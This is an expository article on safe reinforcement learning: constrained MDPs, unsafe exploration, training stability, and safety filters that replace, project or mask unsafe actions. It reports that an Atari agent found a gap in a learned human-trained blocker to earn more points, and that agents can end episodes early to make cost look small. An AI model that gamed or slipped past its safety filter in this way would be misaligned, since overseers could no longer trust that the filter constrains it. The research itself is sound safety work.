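# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: their effect on training stability and unsafe exploration

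## Constraints, unsafe actions and training runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions rather than being shown the right ones. It receives a number that scores each result and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers use the method for games, robots, cooling data centres and fine-tuning language models. Because the program has to try actions before it can know where they lead, some of them may do damage. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it as covering safety constraints both while the program learns and after it is deployed.

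People hope a safety constraint will both reduce unsafe actions during training and make training more stable, but it can do either one without the other.

### The learning loop

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action (how hard to drive each motor) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In tasks with no natural end, this sum could grow forever, so *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines their return as a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ below 1.

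A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the agent's probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the network's weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is an expectation because both the policy and the environment can be random, so the same policy can earn different returns each time it runs.

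Exploration means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know. An untrained policy explores by default because its choices are close to random. Later in training, the algorithm has to deliberately keep some randomness, or the agent would settle on the first acceptable behavior it found. Unsafe exploration means taking unsafe actions during training, whether or not the finished policy takes them.

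Chance affects the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions, the environment, and the choice of stored experiences for each update. The software uses a random number generator for all of these, and the random seed is the number that starts the generator. A run is one complete training with one seed, and its learning curve plots return against training time. Runs of the same algorithm on the same task may have very different learning curves if their seeds differ.

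### An average limit and a rule for every step

Safety needs a signal of its own next to reward. This signal is the cost, which counts or weighs unsafe events: say 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The standard model that includes it is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.) Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost, which is the same kind of sum with costs in place of rewards. The problem is then:

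maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer picks. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. One reason is convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can put a price on cost (the Lagrange multiplier), fold it into the reward and go on much as before.

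A hard rule looks similar on paper:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, with probability 1

Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The constraint no longer takes an expectation, so low costs at other steps cannot make up for a high cost at one step.

A hard rule also requires the designer to define an unsafe action. An action is unsafe if it breaks the rule immediately or leads to a state from which breaking the rule is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) includes this in its test for a verified action: every state that could follow must be safe, and must itself offer an action that keeps the system safe, up to the end of the episode. If the agent starts in a state that meets these conditions, it always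 has a safe action available.

### The ledge

A one-step example shows the difference between the two formulations. A robot can take a shortcut along a ledge for reward 10, take a path for reward 6, or wait for reward 0. The shortcut carries a 10% chance of a fall, and the other two options carry no risk. A fall adds 1 to the cost and does not change the reward. Before training, the robot's policy gives the shortcut, the path and waiting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

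Suppose the designer sets a limit of 0.02 falls per choice. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, it falls 0.1p times per choice on average, so the limit means p ≤ 0.2. Otherwise it should take the path, because waiting earns nothing. The expected reward is then 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. This grows with p, so the best policy uses the full limit, taking the shortcut 20% of the time and the path 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 6.8. Under exclusion, where some mechanism stops the robot from ever executing the shortcut, the best policy is to take the path every time.

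| Policy | Shortcut | Path | Wait | Expected reward | Falls per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, untrained | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Best with no constraint | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Best under the soft constraint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.8 | 0.02 |
| Best under exclusion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The policy in the third row fully satisfies its constraint and still takes the ledge one time in five. This is expected, because the constraint permits some risk and an optimal policy will take that risk if doing so raises the reward. Excluding the ledge gives up 0.8 of reward per choice and avoids 0.02 falls, or 40 units of reward for every fall avoided. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a fall is.

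(The untrained policy happens to earn 6.8 as well. Training under the soft constraint has bought no reward at all here, only safety, which it paid for by giving up the pointless waiting.)

If the designer sets the limit to zero, a policy meets the constraint only if the robot never falls, because cost is never negative. The best policy is then to take the path every time, as it is under exclusion. The two approaches still differ during training, because a constrained robot that starts with the first policy will fall off the ledge a number of times before it learns to keep its average cost at zero.

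### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Between an average limit and an absolute rule there is a middle ground. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety:

- Soft: the method encourages the agent to respect the constraint. It may permit violations and charge for them in the objective, or it may bound only the expected total cost, as the CMDP does.
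- Probabilistic: at each step the constraint holds with at least some stated probability p.
- Hard: the constraint holds at every step. This is the probabilistic version with p = 1.

One system can have constraints of different levels. Brunke and colleagues give the typical example of a robot with hard limits on its motors and soft limits on where it may go.

Under soft constraints, as Krasowski and colleagues describe them, the agent can explore every action and state regardless of safety. It usually learns a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee. Probabilistic methods restrict what the agent may try, but occasionally fail to detect an unsafe action. With a hard guarantee, the agent only ever tries safe actions. This requires prior knowledge in the form of a model that covers everything about the system relevant to safety, whereas a soft constraint needs no model because the agent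 learns what is dangerous by encountering it.

A rule that an agent must never do anything unsafe may be impossible to satisfy when outcomes are random. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. Without randomness, each state is either safe or unsafe. With randomness, there may be states in which every available action carries some risk, so there may be no policy that never breaks the rule. It is then sensible to require only that the probability of a violation be small. Their example is an autonomous taxi whose specification caps the chance of a collision at 0.5%.

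A guarantee of 98% safety at each step leaves only about a 13% chance of completing 100 independent steps without a violation. A joint chance constraint instead bounds the probability of any violation in the whole episode. Wachi and colleagues call this constraint quite challenging to solve directly and describe a common workaround, which is to bound the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that number, so a soft limit can provide a probabilistic guarantee if it is tight enough. For example, if episodes average 0.02 unsafe steps, at most 2% of them contain any. Research benchmarks often set much looser limits. The usual limit in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, is a cost of 25 per episode, and a policy can meet it while incurring cost in every episode.

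The strength of a guarantee is also separate from the period it covers. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence, when learning has settled. Methods for hard per-step rules typically cover training and methods for cumulative limits typically do not, but there are exceptions in both directions. According to their table, DOPE guarantees the average limit during training too. Sauté RL works with a cumulative limit that must hold with probability 1, but its guarantee applies only after convergence. The table lists no safety guarantee in either period for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), one of the best-known CMDP methods.

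### Safe result, safe training, steady training

Reports on training runs often conflate three questions: whether the final policy is safe, whether the agent acted safely during training, and whether training was stable. Evidence on one question is weak evidence on the others.

The definition of the CMDP allows training to be unsafe even when the final policy is safe, as *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) explains. An algorithm starts from a random policy π₀ and produces π₁, π₂ and so on. The limit C(π) ≤ d applies only to the last policy. The damage done in training is proportional to the sum of C(πᵢ) over all the policies along the way, which the constraint does not limit. In the ledge example, suppose the probability of taking the shortcut falls evenly from 0.5 to 0.2 over 1,000 training choices. The final policy meets its limit exactly, but the robot has fallen about 35 times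 during training.

Mani and colleagues also worry that a policy with a low average cost can still produce an occasional episode with a very high one, since one such episode in a thousand barely changes the average.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) compared algorithms on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, and CPO took roughly 1.5 million of its 5 million training steps to meet the cost limit. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CPO and a Lagrangian method both learned the tasks but broke the constraint during training and after convergence. Both papers propose a rival algorithm, so the baselines may not have been tuned very hard, but neither result is surprising for methods that carry no safety guarantee.

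The usual ways of reporting results make unsafe actions during training easy to miss. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that the metrics in common benchmarks either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it, and proposes counting consecutive costly steps. It also warns that an agent may learn to end episodes early where the environment allows it, which makes its total cost look small.

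*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a safe policy, a high reward and few violations during training as separate goals that conflict with each other. Cautious exploration may keep the agent from finding a better policy, or even a safer one, because an action can look dangerous only because the agent has too little data about it.

Training stability can refer to oscillation within a run or variance between runs. Oscillation is the swinging of return or cost during a single run. Variance is how much results differ among runs that are identical except for the seed. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures the two separately. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) aims to improve the stability of each run and does not address agreement among seeds.

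In the ledge example, a training run can oscillate even when there is no variance between runs. Suppose the probability of the shortcut keeps swinging between 0.1 and 0.3, with the path taking the rest. The expected reward then swings between 6.4 and 7.2, and the run is over the limit on falls half the time. If every seed produces the same swings, the variance between runs is zero. Runs can also vary widely without oscillating. For example, three runs with smooth curves might settle at different rewards, one on the best soft-constrained policy at 6.8, one on the path at 6, and one stuck waiting at 0. The stuck run breaks no safety rule, so excluding the shortcut would not help it.

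Chan and colleagues also distinguish both of these from the variability of a fixed policy. A finished policy that falls 0.02 times per choice will fall twice in 100 choices on average, but quite often it will not fall at all, and sometimes it will fall four times. That spread comes from testing on a limited sample, so it is not evidence of how training went.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. If one group had been trained with a new safety constraint, the difference would have looked like an effect of the constraint.

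Much of this variance can come from a handful of runs. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an agent to control simulated bodies from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On the task of making a two-legged figure walk, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those did not improve in the next 500 either. Over ten seeds, the average return on this task was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. The runs that learned stayed fairly close together, so the large deviation comes mostly from the runs that failed.

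## Deciding whether to exclude unsafe actions during training

Excluding unsafe actions prevents damage while the agent learns, and it can keep the agent from entering a state it cannot leave. But someone has to build a filter that recognises unsafe actions, the filter may block actions the agent needs, and the agent may come to depend on it. The decision depends on whether unsafe actions do real harm during training, whether anyone can recognise them in advance, whether the remaining actions are enough to learn the task, and whether the filter will still be there after training.

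### Can an unsafe action do real harm?

Excluding unsafe actions is usually unnecessary in a simulator, because failures there use up only computing time. If a simulated robot falls, the software puts it back on its feet and starts the next episode. The agent can learn from the fall, and a penalty gives it a reason to avoid falling again. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested exclusion on Atari video games in *Trial without Error*. An agent's deaths in these games do no real harm, so the researchers had to designate certain outcomes as catastrophes to prevent.

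In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) argue that changing the objective may be acceptable for a robot that can survive a few failures, but that a system that must never fail needs limits on what it can try. Their example is a car turning across traffic.

Resets matter because most exploration methods assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. The technical term is ergodicity: in an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems break this assumption. A helicopter that has crashed cannot fly itself home. They define safe exploration by the ability to return. Suppose the agent leaves its home state s₀ and explores with some policy until a recall at time T. The policy is δ-safe if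 there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ

where δ is a safety level that the designer picks. The probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the environment as well as chance, and a single return policy has to serve for every environment that the agent considers possible. Knowing that one of two paths leads home is not enough if the robot cannot tell which.

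In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study an agent without such a restriction that is guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that some untried course of action would yield more reward. They prove that, as a result, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated. The guarantee of optimality still holds, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, and no policy does better from inside a trap.

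The proof relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. If an environment did offer such a course, the agent could find it and stop exploring.

The theorem shows that an agent cannot learn everything by trial and error and also be sure of avoiding traps. It needs information from another source, such as a model, a region known to be safe or a person to ask. The theorem has limited bearing on any particular robot, though. Ordinary training does not aim for optimality in every computable environment, and "with probability 1" refers to an unlimited future, so the result does not predict how often real agents would break.

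Training in a simulator only postpones the problem if the agent keeps learning after deployment. The simulator may also be inaccurate, and Saunders and colleagues point out that people are especially hard to simulate, even though safety matters most in tasks that involve them. Isolating a simulator from real systems is difficult too, and in 2026 language-model agents reached real systems during training, as a later section describes.

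### Can anyone recognise an unsafe action in advance?

A filter has to evaluate an action before the agent takes it. At each decision, Isele and colleagues' software predicts the positions of their turning car and all nearby traffic until the car has crossed the intersection, and adds a margin for error. If an action would make the car's region overlap with another vehicle's, the software masks it, and the agent picks one of the remaining accelerations or waits. The researchers trained each network on 20,000 simulated trials and report no collisions.

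Their guarantee is much weaker than that record. It assumes that other drivers follow a known distribution and are not trying to cause a crash. In their worked example, the chance of another vehicle leaving its predicted region is at most just under 1%. At that limit, each vehicle could leave its region more than a hundred times in 20,000 trials. The clean record is probably due more to wide margins and well-behaved simulated traffic than to the guarantee.

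Some risks accumulate over repeated actions. Suppose an action carries a 1% chance of leaving the agent unable to return home, and the designer wants at least a 90% chance that it can. The agent can then take the action ten times (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) but not eleven (0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895). A list of forbidden actions cannot express this limit, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case efficiently, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that also excludes some safe policies.

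The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation. The agent starts in a region known to be safe, uses its measurements there to predict which neighbouring actions are also safe, and tries only those. The agent must be given the starting region, and the method covers only deterministic environments with a finite number of states.

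An agent without a model or a safe starting region may have to learn which actions are dangerous by taking them. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbid the agent to repeat it. Several agents can share a table, so that each avoids the mistakes the others have already made.

They tested this on a grid where some tiles occasionally held lava, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping in lava. They added the table to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. With a single agent, PPO with the table was the only method to converge to the optimal policy. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still, though some of its five runs found the optimum. Ten agents with a shared table converged about ten times faster than ten agents with separate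 ones.

The method works only if the environment is discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns immediately which action caused the catastrophe. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a car crashes after a long skid, the mistake was the action that started the skid, so recording the last action before the crash does not prevent another crash. The grid also suited the method, because Shperberg and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to generalise from one lava tile to another, which left no general rule for other algorithms to learn. The agent can still make each mistake once, which is unacceptable if a single mistake could kill someone.

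*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the table with a neural network that learns to predict the consequences of actions, including violations of the safety rule. This filter can generalise, but it too needs unsafe examples. On a fixed grid, agents with the filter averaged 1,262 violations during training, against 2,306 for agents without one. On randomly generated grids the filter barely helped, with an average of 14,018 violations against 15,309. A filter that looked ahead using the simulator's own program, and so had a correct model from the start, allowed no violations on either kind of grid.

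**Human blocking.** A person can often foresee danger without a formal model. Saunders and colleagues had a human watch every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the recorded decisions, and it replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

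Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With unsafe actions blocked, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

In Road Runner, the agent could gain by getting past the filter, because dying at the right moment on the first level let it replay part of that level and collect more points than it could on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the average death rate by a factor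 of 20. A learned filter can therefore look reliable for a long time before the agent happens to find a gap in it.

They also chose catastrophes that a last-moment action can avert. A human would find it harder to prevent the speeding car's crash in the previous section, because the mistake comes well before the crash.

The main cost of this method is human attention. The time required is

C = t × ρ × N

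where t is the time that a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations that the person must watch to get one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But ρ grows as the agent improves, because it attempts fewer catastrophes. For an agent that already avoids most of them, ρ would be about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents take a very long time to reach all the dangerous rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

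Later systems try to reduce the human supervisor's workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains, alongside the first agent, a second one that decides when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A human can still step in as a backup.

An agent could also save human labour by asking for help only when it needs to. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when this can succeed. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of getting through all the rounds safely. The usual goal in learning theory is much weaker, requiring only that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An agent that makes 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million rounds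 has an average loss of only 0.1%.

One analysis assumes that an agent can apply a mentor's advice to similar situations, with a loss at most proportional to the difference between them. Even so, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could have avoided one every time. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where nothing dangerous can happen, there is an algorithm for which both the rate of asking and the total risk beyond the mentor's own approach zero.

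Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Both results depend on a mentor who is safe to imitate, and neither guarantees that the agent will be safer than that mentor.

### Can the agent still learn the task?

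Even if every action a filter blocks is unsafe, the filter may prevent the agent from learning. Kim, Kothari and colleagues encountered this problem with a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a rigid harness (*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, 2023). Their filter predicts where the robot and the person will be after the next step and flags any action that could cause a collision. A suppression factor sets how strongly the filter acts. At 0 the robot can never take a flagged action, at 1 the filter has no effect, and values in between make flagged actions less likely. For example, a factor of 0.5 would lower the untrained ledge robot's probability of taking the shortcut from 0.5 to about 0.33, after rescaling.

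They trained the robot in a simulator with different factors. In all but the last row below, the filter was fully on during testing.

| Factor in training | Ideal sensors: episodes without collision | Ideal sensors: collisions per episode | Noisy sensors: episodes without collision | Noisy sensors: collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full suppression) | training diverged | training diverged | training diverged | training diverged |
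| 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 1.80 | 64% | 2.52 |
| 1 (filter only in testing) | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| 1, and no filter in testing | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |

Full suppression made training diverge with both kinds of sensor. Kim and colleagues think this was probably because the robot explored too little. That is plausible, but they report no test of it. With noisy sensors, a factor of 0.5 gave the best results.

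The smaller differences in the table are not very reliable. Every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests 25 test episodes per setting, so 84% and 72% would be only three episodes apart. The table also doesn't show how much results varied across training seeds. A factor of 0.1 was the best choice with ideal sensors. With noisy sensors, it led to slightly more collisions per episode than using no filter, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

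Mild suppression also discourages flagged actions rather than excluding them, since the robot still takes them during training. Kim and colleagues could use it because the resulting collisions happened in a simulator.

Excluding unsafe actions can also make learning easier by removing the need to punish a known mistake repeatedly. Saunders and colleagues found that their agents improved faster and reached much better scores with blocking than with penalties alone, although they had worried that replacing the agent's actions would make the games harder to learn. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that plain PPO stood still in the lava grid because it kept receiving the same large penalty.

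A filter can also keep the agent out of places where learning stops. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. It could go down slopes that it could not climb back up. They measured how much the rover learned in 15,000 steps by the reduction in entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in its map:

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 |
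| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. With the safety constraint set to a cautious level of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much, and at 0.70 it learned far more still. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible. A simpler constraint that averaged the possible terrains and ignored the uncertainty did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. In this test, the rover could not continue once it was stuck. In a simulator that lifted it out of the crater, the constraint would probably have helped much less.

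Too much caution can hold back learning even when no action is forbidden. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) study safety critics, networks that estimate how much cost will follow an action. Conservative critics deliberately overestimate this cost. If they overestimate it everywhere, the policy gets little information about which actions are safer and stops improving. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, agents with a conservative critic averaged a reward of −1.53, compared with 1.98 with an ordinary critic and 3.92 with the version that Bethell and colleagues propose. But on three of the four driving tasks, agents earned more reward with the conservative critic than with the ordinary one.

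Before a long training run, it helps to test the filter on actions from a competent controller or a human demonstration. If it blocks many of them, the agent will probably struggle too.

### Will the filter stay after training?

Saunders and colleagues intended their Blocker to stay on permanently, and their results in Pong support that choice. The trained agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, despite being penalized for each attempt. They tested whether this came from randomness in the policy or from continued learning. While the agent kept learning, it attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode when it sampled actions from its policy and 0.079 when it always chose the most probable action. With learning switched off, the rates were 0.003 and 0, respectively.

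The likely explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which later updates to a network erase what it learned earlier. Once the agent had mastered the game, it rarely encountered catastrophes, so it forgot to avoid them. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The agents that received penalties without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes either. There is therefore good reason to keep the filter while an agent is still learning. A frozen policy might not need one, although a catastrophe rate of zero in Pong is weak evidence for that.

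Excluding unsafe actions has a further drawback if the designer plans to remove the filter, because the agent has never experienced the outcomes that the filter prevented. How safely the agent behaves without the filter depends partly on the training signal it received when the filter intervened, which the next section covers.

The guide robot did fairly well in the opposite case, with the filter absent from training and switched on only for testing. The filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92% with ideal sensors, and from 52% to 72% with noisy ones. For the real robot, Kim and colleagues trained with a factor of 0.5 and then used full suppression. The robot led a sighted person wearing an eye mask along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision.

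### Phasing the filter in

Staged exclusion is a compromise in which the filter starts weak or switched off and becomes stricter during training. He et al. introduced such a schedule for their learned filter, which is untrained at the start. If an untrained filter happens to label every state unsafe, it keeps the agent from exploring and so never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

Their rule is to leave the filter off until its prediction error stops falling quickly. On the grid, they left it off for 10 episodes, the first five of which used random actions. They then switched it on for every third episode, for every second one after 20 episodes, and for all of them after 30. They also made the filter stricter over time. At first it stepped in only when the predicted probability of a violation exceeded 0.5, and they steadily lowered this threshold to 0.125.

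Over the first 100 episodes, agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward on average than agents with the filter on from the start, with five agents in each group. This comparison doesn't measure how many extra violations the schedule caused. He and colleagues leave comparing different schedules to future work.

A filter that starts weak makes sense only where early failures are harmless. On a physical system, the filter should start strict and loosen over time. Saunders and colleagues suggest first setting the Blocker's threshold so low that it also blocks many safe actions, then raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. The method that expands outward from a known safe region also loosens restrictions over time, since the agent gains freedom only as it learns what is safe.

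### From answers to a choice

If failures are harmless and the finished agent will run without a filter, there is little reason to exclude unsafe actions, and a penalty or a cost limit is usually enough. If failures do real harm and there is a trustworthy test for unsafe actions, the filter should be on from the first step. Without such a test, the agent should not explore freely on the real system, but it can train in a simulator or with a person in control. If a good filter makes the task impossible to learn, the designer can loosen it in the simulator but should keep it strict on the hardware.

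The table applies this to three cases. Those of the arm and the grid rely on reasoning alone, because none of the experiments above trained an agent on a real arm beside people or on a power grid. The closest tested case is the car at the intersection.

| | Simulated walker | Physical arm near people | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm in training? | No. A fall costs a reset. | Yes. The arm can injure someone. | Yes on the live grid, no in a simulator. |
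| Trustworthy test in advance? | Rarely. A fall is easy to detect but hard to foresee. | Yes for simple rules on speed and distance, less so for predicting what people will do. | Partly. A grid model can check line limits but may miss chains of failures. |
| Task still learnable? | Doubtful. A strict filter may leave only standing still. | Usually, if the arm can slow down or stop and still reach its work. | Uncertain. Under heavy load, few safe actions may remain. |
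| Filter kept after training? | Usually not. | Yes. | Yes, with human operators as well. |
| Choice | Do not exclude. Use a penalty or a cost limit. | Exclude from the first step on the hardware. Start strict and relax only with evidence. | Train in a simulator and phase the filter in. Exclude at all times on the live grid, and refer unfamiliar situations to an operator. |

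## Excluding unsafe actions by replacement, projection or masking

Safety filters differ in how they handle unsafe actions. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, replacement executes a safe one instead, while projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal. Masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Krasowski and colleagues proposed this classification after searching through 620 papers, 47 of which described methods with hard guarantees during both training and deployment. Replacement was the most common of the three.

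### The safety function

All of these filters need a test for safety, which Krasowski and colleagues write as a function:

φ(s, a) = 1 if a verifier has shown that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise

The verifier must never accept an unsafe action, but it can reject a safe one that it cannot prove safe. A_φ(s) denotes the set of verified actions in state s. The more safe actions this set leaves out, the fewer the agent can try while learning.

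φ(s, a) is 1 only if every possible next state s′ is safe and A_φ(s′) contains at least one action. A filter that checked only whether the next state was safe could let the car from the first section get too close to the wall to stop in time, leaving no safe action.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig note in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that some earlier filters look only one step ahead. Even the stricter test works only if the agent starts in a state that has a verified action. In their experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw a random starting state, check whether the filter can find a safe plan from it, and draw again if it cannot.

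There are two common ways to compute φ. One is to compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of states where some controller can keep the system forever despite disturbances. The filter then only has to check that every state reachable in the next step lies in this set. The other is to search at each step for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a region known to be safe. If the search fails at a later step, the filter can continue its previous plan.

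Both can require a lot of computation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a well-known technique, becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state dimensions, and a drone moving in three dimensions has twelve. Other techniques scale better but can represent only certain shapes of safe set. The guarantee always requires a model of the system and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds.

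### Replacement

With replacement, the agent proposes an action a and the filter executes

a^φ = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

where ψ is a replacement function that always returns a verified action. It can pick one at random from A_φ(s), or it can call a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. A failsafe controller has the advantage that the filter needs only one safe action and never has to work out the whole set. Some designs stay closer to the agent's wishes by having it submit a ranked list, from which the filter executes the highest-ranked safe action.

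### Projection

Projection solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

a^φ = the action â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the proposed action is safe, the distance is zero and the action doesn't change. The method suits continuous actions such as motor forces or steering angles. It may make no sense for a discrete list of actions, which may have no useful distance between them. On the ledge from the first section, for example, it isn't clear whether taking the path or waiting is closer to taking the shortcut.

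Engineers often express the constraint through a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. If the actions enter the equations of motion linearly, the filter can quickly find the safe action closest to the proposed one. But finding a suitable barrier function is hard, especially when obstacles move. The alternative is model predictive control, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a known safe region while changing the proposed action as little as possible.

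### Masking

Masking acts before the agent chooses. For a discrete list of actions, it sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they again sum to 1:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (sum of π(a′ | s) over all verified actions a′)

On the ledge, masking the shortcut changes the untrained policy's probabilities to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the path and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for waiting. Replacement gives different results, which depend on the replacement function:

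| | Shortcut | Path | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy, no filter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement that always waits | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Masking preserves the policy's relative preferences, so taking the path stays 1.5 times as likely as waiting. Random replacement moves the probabilities towards equality, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.

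Some algorithms learn the value Q(s, a) of each action rather than a policy, and they update Q using the highest action value in the next state. The mask has to apply to this update too, so that the maximum is taken over verified actions only. Otherwise, the agent may value a state for a reward that it can never collect there.

Masking requires knowing the whole set of safe actions, which takes one check per action if the actions are discrete. Krasowski and colleagues found no method for continuous actions in the literature, so they developed one that scales the full range of actions down to the safe range. For example, if steering commands range from −1 to 1 but only those from −0.6 to 0.6 are safe, their mask multiplies every command by 0.6. This changes 0.9 to 0.54, but it also changes 0.5 to 0.3, although 0.5 was already safe. The method works only if both ranges are boxes with the same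 centre, so when the safe set has another shape, the filter has to discard part of it.

Projection would leave a command of 0.5 unchanged and turn 0.9 into 0.6. If the untrained policy picks commands uniformly between −1 and 1, 40% of them are unsafe. Projection turns half of these into −0.6 and half into 0.6, so the agent tries each edge of the safe set 20% of the time, far more often than any point inside it.

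### Recording a corrected action

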